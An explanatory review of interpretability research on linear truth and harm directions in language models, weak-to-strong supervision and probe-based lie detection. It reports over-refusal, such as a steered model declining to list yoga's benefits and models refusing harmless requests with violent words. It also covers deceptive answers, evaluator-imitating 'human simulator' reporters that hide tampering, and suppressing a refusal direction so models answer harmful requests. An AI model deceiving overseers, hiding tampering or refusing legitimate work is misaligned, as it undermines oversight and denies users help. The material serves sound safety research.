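# Linear representations of truth and harm, and whether weak labels can elicit safety traits

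## Why might weak labels only need to point at a concept the model already has?

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's activations. If a model's output varies with some property of a sentence, such as its language or whether it is true, the activations must encode that property in some form.

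Researchers look for these properties with deliberately simple tools. The most common is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a frozen model's activations. To build a probe for truth, they feed the model statements known to be true or false, record one activation x for each, and fit a vector of weights w and a constant b so that w · x + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. They then test the probe on new statements. A difference-in-means direction is even simpler to compute. Researchers average the activations of the true statements and subtract the average for the false ones. They can use the resulting vector as w in a probe, or add it to the activations while the model runs to see whether the output changes.

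A probe's accuracy on fresh examples measures decodability, which is how well someone can read a property from the model's activations, whether or not the model uses it. Probes can often distinguish true statements from false ones, and harmful requests from harmless ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites 2022 work in which Collin Burns and colleagues recovered truth-related directions without truth labels or direct supervision of the model's internal states. These results suggest that a supervisor who wants an honest or harmless model may only have to indicate which of the model's existing concepts is relevant, rather than explain truth or harm to it. A fallible supervisor might be able to do that.

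### The weak-to-strong setup

Developers shape chat models' behaviour largely through human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training reinforces the answers they rate highly. This method depends on raters being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) asked what happens when raters cannot do this, for instance because a model has written a million lines of code that no human could check. The researchers had no superhuman model to test, so they studied an analogy in which a small language model takes the place of the human.

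They first finetune a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for a task, then have it label new examples. Some of these weak labels are wrong, because the weak supervisor is less able than the model they are about to train. They then finetune a much larger model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone. For comparison, they finetune the same large model on correct labels to get a strong ceiling, their estimate of what it can do when it isn't limited by its supervision. They ran this on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on the comparisons between answers that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, with models that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

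To score the student they use the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test examples right, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The student has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor. If the ceiling were 90%, the gap would be 30 points and the same 12-point gain would give a PGR of only 0.4.

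It is odd that a student should beat its supervisor at all. Training rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels, mistakes included.

### Eliciting and teaching

Burns and colleagues attribute the student's advantage to what the large model already learned in pretraining. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. In that case "we simply need the weak supervisor to elicit what the strong model already knows", and the supervisor's ignorance matters less than it would if it had to teach the concept.

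Eliciting a capability and teaching a new one can both raise a model's score, so a higher score doesn't show which has happened. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making behaviours the model can already reach more likely, and creation as enlarging the set of behaviours it can reach. The kind of training isn't enough to tell them apart. Finetuning on good enough demonstrations can add behaviours the model would never have produced, and reinforcement learning under tight constraints may only amplify existing ones.

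*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring, in bits, the difference between teaching a model a concept and eliciting one it already has. The method presents the training labels one at a time and scores each as −log₂ of the probability the model gave it before learning from it. It then adds up these scores and subtracts the total that the trained model would get on the same number of new labels. The result is the information the model has learned and can use on new cases. Suppose two models start at chance on a yes-or-no task and end up perfect, but one stays at chance for only ten labels and the other for ten thousand. The first has learned ten bits and the second ten thousand. Both have the same accuracy before and after training, but it is far more plausible that the first already had the rule.

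Before the weak-to-strong experiments, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, considered how to elicit knowledge from a model more capable than its supervisor. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and humans approve the plans whose footage looks good. But the footage can look just as good when a plan swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the system has to work out what really happens in the room, so that information should be somewhere inside it. The report considers training a "reporter", an extra output that answers questions about the room, on easy cases where humans are sure of the answer. The reporter might then answer the hard cases correctly too, because translating what the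 system has already worked out seems the most natural way to answer.

They also describe how this could fail. One possible reporter, the direct translator, translates the predictor's representation of the room into human terms. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a human would conclude from the footage. Both give the same answers on the easy cases, so the training data cannot distinguish them. When there is undetectable tampering, however, the human simulator reports that all is well. If the human labellers make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and so fits the training data better than the direct translator does.

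Truth labels are also ambiguous between truthfulness, which is saying what is true, and honesty, which is saying what one believes. Burns and colleagues also adopt this distinction, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y = y in the world. It is honest if no other value of Y is more probable according to the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes. For example, a chatbot whose training text ends in 2023 may honestly name an official who has since left office. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the two properties coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information to infer the answer. A less capable or less informed agent can give an honest answer that is false, and a correct label can then penalise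 that answer. Training a model on truth labels to make it honest therefore relies on the model being right about most of the labelled cases.

### Four premises

Burns and colleagues give their argument in a paragraph and return to parts of it later in the paper. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. The strong model represents the concept. Its activations distinguish true statements from false ones, or harmful requests from harmless ones.
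2. The representation is salient, which means that training or prompting picks out this concept more readily than other concepts that fit the same labels.
3. The weak labels agree with the concept better than they agree with its rivals.
4. Training on those labels converges on the concept, and does not go on to reproduce the supervisor's errors.

Burns and colleagues state outright that strong pretrained models "should" satisfy the first premise. They hope that the concept is salient, and list a good definition of salience among their open questions; the field still has no agreed measure of it. They leave the premise about agreement mostly implicit, but acknowledge that plain finetuning works against convergence. To address this, they test an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those contradict the weak labels.

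Probe accuracy is direct evidence for the first premise only. Researchers train truth probes on correct labels, so a probe that scores 95% shows that correct labels are enough to locate a truth-related direction in that model. The score doesn't compare truth with a statement's other properties, such as its topic, its sentiment, or whether most people would agree with it, which may be just as easy to read from the same activations. Probing the student also can't establish whether weak labels agree with truth, because that depends on the supervisor. Nor can it establish whether finetuning converges on truth, because that depends on how the student's weights change, and probing leaves them fixed.

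Burns and colleagues suggest that how linearly a model represents a task could be one measure of how salient the task is. If they are right, a good probe score is also evidence for the second premise, but this is a conjecture about training and needs its own experiments.

### How many labels does pointing take?

Under ideal conditions, a few labels are enough to identify a concept the model already has. Suppose the model has K candidate concepts, each of which sorts every example into yes or no, and the supervisor wants one of them. If every label is correct, each rules out at most half of the remaining candidates on average, so finding one concept among 1,000 takes at best about log₂(1,000), or 10 labels. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) derives this minimum from Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably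 any procedure can identify the right candidate when the data carry too little information about it. Identifying one of K candidates takes log₂(K) bits, and n yes-or-no observations carry at most n bits. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives the same minimum for a learner that chooses its own questions, so choosing examples carefully does not lower it.

Now let each label be right with probability p, with errors that fall at random. Such a label carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where

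H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the uncertainty that the noise adds. The same quantity appears in *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (2013) for a search among hypotheses with unreliable answers. The number of labels must therefore be at least about

log₂(K) / (1 − H(p)).

For p = 0.7, H(p) is about 0.881, which leaves 0.119 bits per label. With K = 1,000, the lower bound is 9.97 / 0.119, or about 84 labels. If the learner may fail 5% of the time, Fano's inequality lowers the bound to a little over 71.

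The number of candidates has little effect on the minimum number of labels needed. Going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles the minimum, from 84 to 168. Label accuracy has a much larger effect. With a thousand candidates, the minimum is 19 labels if they are 90% accurate and 343 if they are 60% accurate. At 50% accuracy, no number of labels is enough.

All these figures are averages over the possible labels. Donoway and colleagues stress that a single label can sometimes remove far more than one bit of uncertainty. If just one of 1,000 candidates predicts "yes" for some example and the (correct) label is "yes", that label identifies the right candidate, a gain of almost 10 bits. But a learner with no prior preference among the candidates should give that "yes" a probability of only 1 in 1,000, and the average gain from the label is about 0.01 bits. Donoway and colleagues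 conclude that a few well-chosen examples may be enough to determine which of its abilities a pretrained model applies.

This floor is a minimum, and a learner may need more labels. Suppose a learner picks the candidate that matches the most labels, and each rival disagrees with the intended concept on a random half of the examples. At p = 0.7 and K = 1,000, a standard bound guarantees that the learner picks the intended concept 95% of the time with about 230 labels, which is still very few by the standards of machine learning.

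This depends on the candidates disagreeing about the labelled examples. If each rival disagrees with the intended concept on only 5% of them, the same guarantee requires about 2,400 labels. Labels cannot distinguish the intended concept from a rival that always agrees with it on those examples, as the direct translator and the human simulator do on easy questions.

The other assumption is that errors fall at random. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that random flips don't change how hypotheses rank on average. If the intended concept matches a fraction p of the labels, a rival that differs from it on a fraction d of the examples matches p − d(2p − 1). This is smaller whenever p is above one half, so random errors guarantee the premise about agreement in that case. At p = 0.7, a rival that differs on half the examples matches only 50% of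 the labels.

Weak supervisors' mistakes depend on the example. Burns and colleagues describe such mistakes in their small models as much harder to deal with than uniform noise. A supervisor that misjudges one kind of question will tend to misjudge it every time, so "what this supervisor would answer" becomes another candidate concept. It matches every label, while the truth matches 70%. Among ten labels, there is a 97% chance that at least one contradicts the truth and fits the supervisor's rule. More labels of the same kind strengthen the evidence for that rule over the truth. Burns and colleagues accept that in their own setup, plain finetuning on unlimited weak labels should end in perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero.

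Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, then every agent that performs optimally on the training objective under all shifts in its environment simulates the evaluator. Even if the feedback contains no errors, a training method that doesn't favor some equally capable agents over others may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, so long as the evaluator would err somewhere outside the training data. The theorem does not rule out success for methods that do favor some agents, and gradient descent is such a method because it reaches some solutions more easily than others. The argument therefore depends on salience, meaning that truth must be easier for the student to learn than the supervisor's systematic errors.

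We can use the same units to estimate how long such a preference would last. Suppose an ideal Bayesian learner compares two explanations of the labels, "the truth with 30% random errors" and "exactly what the supervisor would say". Each label favours the supervisor's rule by 0.88 bits on average, so if the learner starts out preferring truth by 200 bits, the two explanations become equally likely after about 227 labels. Before then, the learner can have enough labels to pick truth out from a thousand ordinary rivals but too few to favour imitating the supervisor. These numbers are only illustrative, because neural networks are not ideal Bayesian learners and nobody knows how large the initial preference is. But Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern when the student was far larger than the supervisor. The student's accuracy on the true labels often rose at first and then fell, well before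 it had gone through the data once.

A list of separate candidates is a crude picture of concepts that lie along directions in a continuous space. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study the continuous case in small two-layer networks. Their strong model starts with an s-dimensional subspace that contains the right direction, inside a d-dimensional space, and must find the direction from a weak model's outputs. They prove that it can do so with a number of examples that grows as s^(3/2) and, apart from logarithmic factors, does not depend on d. A learner without the subspace needs a number that grows at least in proportion to d. If d = 4,096 and s = 64, the two numbers are 512 and 4,096, ignoring constants. The proof shows that pointing can take few examples in a more realistic geometry, but it assumes much of what is at issue. It takes the subspace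 as given, which is the first premise, and it assumes that the weak model's own features already lie almost along the right direction, which is close to the third. Even then, the weak model's errors limit how accurate the student's direction is guaranteed to be.

If the premises hold, truth and harm should be among the easiest concepts to elicit. Probes can read both from the activations, and a few hundred labels that are 70% accurate could be enough to single out either one. Yet when their largest model was the student, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap on ordinary language tasks, but only about a tenth on predicting which answers people prefer, the task closest to the one developers use to make chat models safe. The premises don't explain why safety traits seem to gain less from weak labels than plain task accuracy does.

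## How far do language models encode truth as a direction?

The argument for weak labels assumes that a strong model's activations already distinguish true statements from false ones. A probe's high accuracy on one set of sentences is weak evidence for this, because other properties of the sentences usually vary with truth. For example, true sentences about which country a city is in also pair names that often occur together. Experiments that train a probe on one kind of statement and test it on another are more informative.

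Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote sets of short true and false statements to study how language models represent truth, and several later studies reuse them. One set places cities in countries ("The city of Baghdad is in China"), one gives English meanings for Spanish words (354 statements), and one compares pairs of numbers (1,980 statements). Each has a matching set of opposites, made by inserting "not" or replacing "larger" with "smaller". They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The statements are simple enough that these models have very probably learned which are true. To remove accidental clues, Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so a sentence that ends in "China" is not especially likely to be true.

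To decide where to read the activations, they ran a model on a false statement and swapped in activations from a true version, one token and layer at a time. Swaps over the statement's last word and full stop pushed the model from answering "FALSE" towards "TRUE". This suggests that the activations there carry information about the whole sentence, so the probes read those.

Their main probe uses the difference-in-means direction. The usual alternative, logistic regression, fits the boundary that best separates the two classes, which can tilt its weights away from the concept of interest. Suppose truth lies along one direction and sentence length along another, and the two are not perpendicular. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the effect of length. The difference between the two class averages stays on the truth direction if true and false statements are equally long on average.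 In the two larger models, both kinds of probe transferred to new datasets about equally well.

In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on "larger" and "smaller" number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about the meaning of Spanish words. These two kinds of statement have almost nothing in common apart from being true or false. However, Marks and Tegmark centred their data by subtracting the average activation, so they tested whether a direction transfers but not where to put the threshold, which is also needed to judge a single new sentence.

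A probe could also pass many of these tests by measuring how probable the text is. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability the 70B model gives it is 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the Spanish translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions of these sets. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model rates "France" as the most probable country, although it makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained a control probe on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text whose last token was either the most likely or the 100th most likely. It did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on sets where truth and probability are negatively correlated, so the truth probes must be detecting more than textual probability.

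### Why negation needs a second direction

A probe trained only on affirmative statements often fails on sentences that contain "not". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reported equally basic failures in two earlier kinds of probe: a small neural network that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained on labelled statements, and the unsupervised method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022. The tests used LLaMA 30B, according to a shorter account of the paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

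Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of their 13B model, the direction from false to true for city statements points almost opposite to the one for negated city statements. The two directions become perpendicular in later layers and eventually align. Their explanation is that the model also represents how closely two things are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether the sentence says that Beijing is in China or that it is not, so association correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Training on both sets stops a probe from relying on association. When they added the negated city statements to the training data, accuracy improved mainly on negated statements about Spanish translations, a topic the probes had not been trained on.

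Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a model with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the set of statements. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in every case. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements, but it runs the opposite way for negated ones.

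The failure on negation follows from this equation. For affirmative statements, the difference between the average true and average false activation is 2(t_G + t_P), and for negated statements it is 2(t_G − t_P). If a probe trained on affirmative statements uses t_G + t_P as its weights, the gap between its average scores for true and false negated statements is

2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

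If t_P is longer than t_G, the gap is negative and the probe classifies negated statements backwards. If the two are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe is at chance. If t_G is longer, the probe transfers at least partly. Marks and Tegmark saw these three arrangements in successive layers. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements repairs the probe because the t_P terms cancel, leaving 2t_G.

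The product τp is +1 exactly when the sentence would be true with any "not" removed. So for "Beijing is not in China", the polarity-sensitive truth direction t_P may record whether Beijing is in China, or only whether the two names are associated. t_G may record whether the full sentence is true, including the "not".

Bürger and colleagues compared directions by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every pair is in the wrong order. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, t_G reached 0.98 on a mixture of affirmative and negated statements about six topics. The team then averaged out differences unrelated to truth and found the directions in which the remaining activations varied most. The first two accounted for over 60% of this variation and nearly coincided with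 t_G and t_P. They accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the raw activations, so truth is a modest part of what the model encodes about a sentence. A similar pair of directions appeared in models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 families.

Bürger and colleagues found no third direction of comparable importance when they added German statements and statements joined by "and" or "or". After they removed the first two directions from the activations, another probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. They therefore claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026), *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying et al., 2026) argues that truth directions range from general to domain-specific. The remaining city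 direction is consistent with that view.

### From statements to answers

People mostly ask chat models questions, so a useful truth direction should apply to answers as well as to isolated statements. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on simple statements and tested them on Llama models from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B. They also replaced Llama 3.1 8B's weights with random ones to check that the probes don't create the structure they find. The AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

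Bao and colleagues' results on negation differ sharply between models. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on the negated versions of all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Disagreeing with Levinstein and Herrmann, they attribute the failures to the weaker models rather than the probes. The evidence partly supports this, since the four kinds of probe gave almost the same results in the more capable models. But they count any AUROC above 0.5 as success. In the equation above, that requires little more than t_G being longer than t_P, and such a probe could still misjudge a large share of negated statements.

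In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes also transferred to compound statements, trivia questions, and multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Wrong worked examples earlier in the prompt hardly changed the probes' performance on MMLU, so the probes responded to the final answer and not to the examples before it. Probes trained on simple statements tended to do better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. These results are good evidence that the direction is not tied to one sentence form.

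Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter answers. They sampled 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55.3% of all the sampled answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These numbers imply that about 80% of the rejected answers were wrong, but so were more than a third of the accepted ones.

None of these tests gives the model a reason to say something false. Bürger and colleagues ran one that did, using short role-play scenarios such as an estate agent who must sell a house with hidden termites. Their probe, trained only on simple statements, correctly classified 94% of 104 clear-cut replies. However, each scenario came in two versions, one with an incentive to lie and one without, so the probe may have relied partly on the wording of the prompt.

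### Probes under role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, isolate this problem. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. This produced 8,916 responses, and the first author checked by hand that each character had answered as intended. A probe can separate the two sets of answers perfectly by recognising the system prompt, the opening instruction that assigns the role. So in a second version of the test, von Klinski and colleagues placed the true and the false answer after the same character's prompt.

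They also built three tests that each set truth against one other property. In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes more probable. In the persona-belief test, the prompt gives the character a private false belief (Nora thinks that 7 × 6 = 13) but does not tell her to express it. In the compliance test, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe must compare a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]".

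The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the probes. The first uses affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words, as in Marks and Tegmark's work and that of Bürger and colleagues. The second presents the same statements as a chat model's replies. The "Did you lie?" probe reads the activations at the model's yes or no when it is asked that question after each answer. The last is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe.

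| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Chat replies plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

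The "Did you lie?" probe looks reliable when the two answers follow different prompts, but it ranks most pairs the wrong way round when both follow the same prompt. The two probes trained on simple statements do much better on same-prompt pairs, and they pass the likelihood test, in line with Marks and Tegmark's control. Their serious failure is on the compliance test, where both nearly always score a wrong answer in the requested brackets above a correct answer in the wrong ones. The training data for the bare-statement probe contained no instructions, so it can't fully explain this failure. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training a chat model to be honest may itself link falsehood with disobedience in the model's activations.

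Their own probe is trained on the chat replies plus one other kind of example. In these examples, the system prompt orders the model to answer a yes-or-no question incorrectly, and the training data include both the obedient false answer and the disobedient true one, labelled by their truth. The obedient answer is also the likelier one, so a probe that relies on either obedience or likelihood gets these examples wrong. The new probe scored at least 0.900 on both versions of the role-play test in all three models. Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, since the extra examples target those two properties. The role-play scores are better evidence that it tracks truth, because the probe's training data contain no characters with false beliefs.

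A linear probe can recover what the assistant would say is true even while the model plays someone who denies it. But training on correctly labeled simple statements produced a direction that mixed truth with compliance, and only examples designed to separate the two corrected this. This matters for the premise about salience, because weak labels are unlikely to come with such examples. There are probably other mixtures that have not yet been found. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt.

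Mahadik and Skapars try to use personas instead of guarding against them. They had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, with every character answering the same questions. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which these averages differ most. They then represent each new response by its positions along those directions and train the probe on these three numbers instead of thousands of activation values. With so few inputs, the probe is less able to learn the quirks of one dataset.

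Across five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets (sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear), these persona coordinates improved transfer between most pairs of datasets, but scores sometimes fell when the training and test examples came from the same dataset. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups, with good transfer within each and poor transfer between them. The persona coordinates helped most between the groups. These results are preliminary because the models have only 3 and 8 billion parameters and one test set has just 22 examples. The method also captures what kind of character is speaking, which can help detect deception without locating truth.

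### Truth, belief or common assertion?

Besides pointing to poor transfer, Levinstein and Herrmann argue on conceptual grounds that the probing methods they examined are unlikely to find a language model's beliefs, even if it has any. One difficulty is that many properties fit the same labels. Nearly everyone who has an opinion agrees that Tokyo is in Japan, so a probe trained on such sentences could track truth, what the model believes, or what a typical author would assert. Marks and Tegmark concede that their statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Bao and colleagues likewise expect their probes to capture an overlap between fact and widely accepted belief.

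Levinstein and Herrmann find that recent arguments against language models having beliefs rest on a philosophical mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein defend the view that language models represent the world, against the objection that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain their behaviour. If they are right, models may have beliefs or representations for a probe to find, and the dispute is over whether a given probe has found them.

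Truth and belief differ where the model is consistently mistaken. A probe that tracks belief should then score the model's false answer as true, while one that tracks truth would score it as false, provided the activations contained the information needed to do so. Most of the experiments exclude such cases on purpose. Marks and Tegmark chose statements that their models very probably understood. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and they discarded every question on which that answer was wrong. Truth and default belief are therefore identical in their data, so we cannot tell from a high score which of the two a probe tracks. Bao and colleagues' trivia questions would be a natural place to look for consistent mistakes, because the models may have repeatedly given the same wrong answer to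 some of them.

If the direction encodes what a model believes, it is the right target for honesty. A model trained to follow it would still repeat its own mistakes, so its truthfulness would depend on how much it knows. It could also still deceive. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably mislead without stating anything false. In the same way, an estate agent who answers a question about termites by praising the new roof misleads the buyer, but a truth probe should not flag the answer because nothing in it is false.

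It is hard to tell whether a probe tracks what a model believes or what most people would agree with. Marks and Tegmark's likelihood control rules out the possibility that the probe measures how probable a string of words is. But people rarely write that Paris is not in Japan, even though almost all of them would agree if asked. A direction for "most people would agree" would therefore pass the likelihood control, and it would also transfer across topics and to negated sentences, as a truth direction does.

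Role-play tests rule out the possibility that the probe follows whatever the current speaker would assert. In von Klinski and colleagues' study, the best probe's scores matched the default assistant's view rather than the flat-earther's. But most people also think the Earth is round, so this result can't show whether the probe tracks the model's beliefs or what people commonly assert. Testing that requires popular misconceptions that the model rejects when asked plainly, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. A probe should score that claim as false if it tracks the model's beliefs and as true if it tracks common assertion. Marks and Tegmark left out intentionally misleading questions of this sort, and they also dropped from one borrowed dataset every claim on which human labellers disagreed. Both choices make the labels cleaner, but they also make it harder to test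 whether a probe tracks common assertion.

The worst of the three possibilities for honesty is that the direction tracks what people commonly assert. A model trained to follow such a direction would behave like the human simulator in the diamond-vault example, giving wrong answers where people are mistaken even if it encodes the correct ones.

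## Is harm one concept inside a model or several?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, which makes harm harder to study than truth. A probe that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones may be detecting the harm, the model's upcoming refusal, or both.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found that a single direction in activation space largely controls whether each model refuses. When they strengthened this direction, the models refused even harmless requests, and when they suppressed it, the models refused far fewer harmful ones.

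One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga when the direction was strengthened, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction might represent harm, so that the model refused because it treated yoga as harmful. Or it might represent only refusal, and the talk of danger is the kind of text that tends to follow a refusal. Arditi and colleagues found the direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Their models normally refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so a direction found this way could represent either harm or refusal.

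### Separating harm from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that chat models answer and harmless ones that they refuse, often because of a violent word. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options" to make money. The experiments used Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B.

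A chat model receives each request inside a template, a fixed set of tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the template, just before the reply. The model has processed the whole request by either point. They suspected that the activations would differ because the models refuse less reliably before processing the closing template tokens.

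Their test relies on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite, whatever their lengths. At each layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused (μ_R) and for harmless requests that it answered (μ_A). They then gave each new activation h a clustering score:

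s(h) = cos(h, μ_R) − cos(h, μ_A)

An activation with a similarity of 0.7 to the refused harmful requests and 0.5 to the answered harmless ones scores 0.2, so it is nearer to the harmful requests. A negative score means the activation is nearer to the harmless ones.

At the last instruction token, harmful requests had positive average scores even when the model answered them, and harmless requests had negative average scores even when it refused them. At the last template token, the scores depended on whether the model refused, so harmful requests it answered had negative average scores and harmless requests it refused had positive ones. In Llama 2, this reversal appeared only in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens, and the last instruction token was the only one where the sign of both groups' average scores matched their harmfulness in all three models.

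The four groups of requests don't all come from the same datasets. The models refuse almost everything in the two benchmarks that supplied the refused harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues had to take many of the answered harmful requests from a third. The refused harmless requests come from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions with alarming words, and answered questions from XSTest also went into the harmless average. This shared source could pull the refused harmless requests towards that average, but it can't easily explain why they move to the other side at the template token. Zhao and colleagues also selected harmful requests separately for the two positions, so the two positions aren't compared on exactly the same requests.

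A linear probe can read the type of harm from activations at the last template token, even though harmful and harmless requests group there mainly by refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear classifier on activations at the last token of the prompt, using only harmful prompts, and it distinguished ten kinds of harm with an average AUROC of 0.937. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B diverge most in the late layers.

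### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed two difference-in-means directions, one for harmfulness at the last instruction token and one for refusal at the last template token. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, but steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals for up to 94% of harmless requests and the refusal direction for up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

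Since both directions can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues designed a task to tell them apart. The prompt describes a user's request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asks whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A direction that makes the request seem more harmful should produce "Certainly", while one that only encourages refusal should produce "No".

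Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction switched the answers from "No" to "Certainly". Steering them along the refusal direction generally left the answers at "No", and steering against it tended to produce "Certainly". For harmful requests, steering against the harmfulness direction produced "No", but steering against the refusal direction did not.

This is better evidence than the low cosine similarity. The harmfulness direction causes a refusal in an ordinary conversation and a "Certainly" here, so it can't simply encourage negative words. It seems to change how the model assesses the request.

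Zhao and colleagues weakened the contrast by applying the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question about harm, but the refusal direction to the whole input, including the template. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect on the earlier tokens alone. The two directions therefore differ in where they were applied as well as in what they represent. The results cover Qwen2 and Llama 3, with different wordings for different models because some answered the original request instead of the question. Zhao and colleagues present their work as an existence proof and don't know whether it holds for models with more than 8 billion parameters.

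### Different directions for different harms

Even if a model represents harm separately from refusal, harm could still be several concepts. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for each category in CatQA, a set of harmful questions sorted by type. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories. The refusal direction for the same category had an average similarity of 0.89 with the other refusal directions.

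Suppose, for example, that harmless requests have an average activation of zero, while fraud and hate requests each lie one unit away, in directions 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5). The average of these two directions is 30 degrees from each, a cosine of 0.87. A probe along this average gives both categories a score of 0.87 and harmless requests a score of 0, so it can detect both, though less cleanly than a probe made for either one.

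Suppose the probe uses only the fraud direction, with its threshold at 0.5, halfway between harmless and fraudulent requests. Hate requests score exactly 0.5 on average, so if their scores are spread symmetrically around that average, the probe misses half of them.

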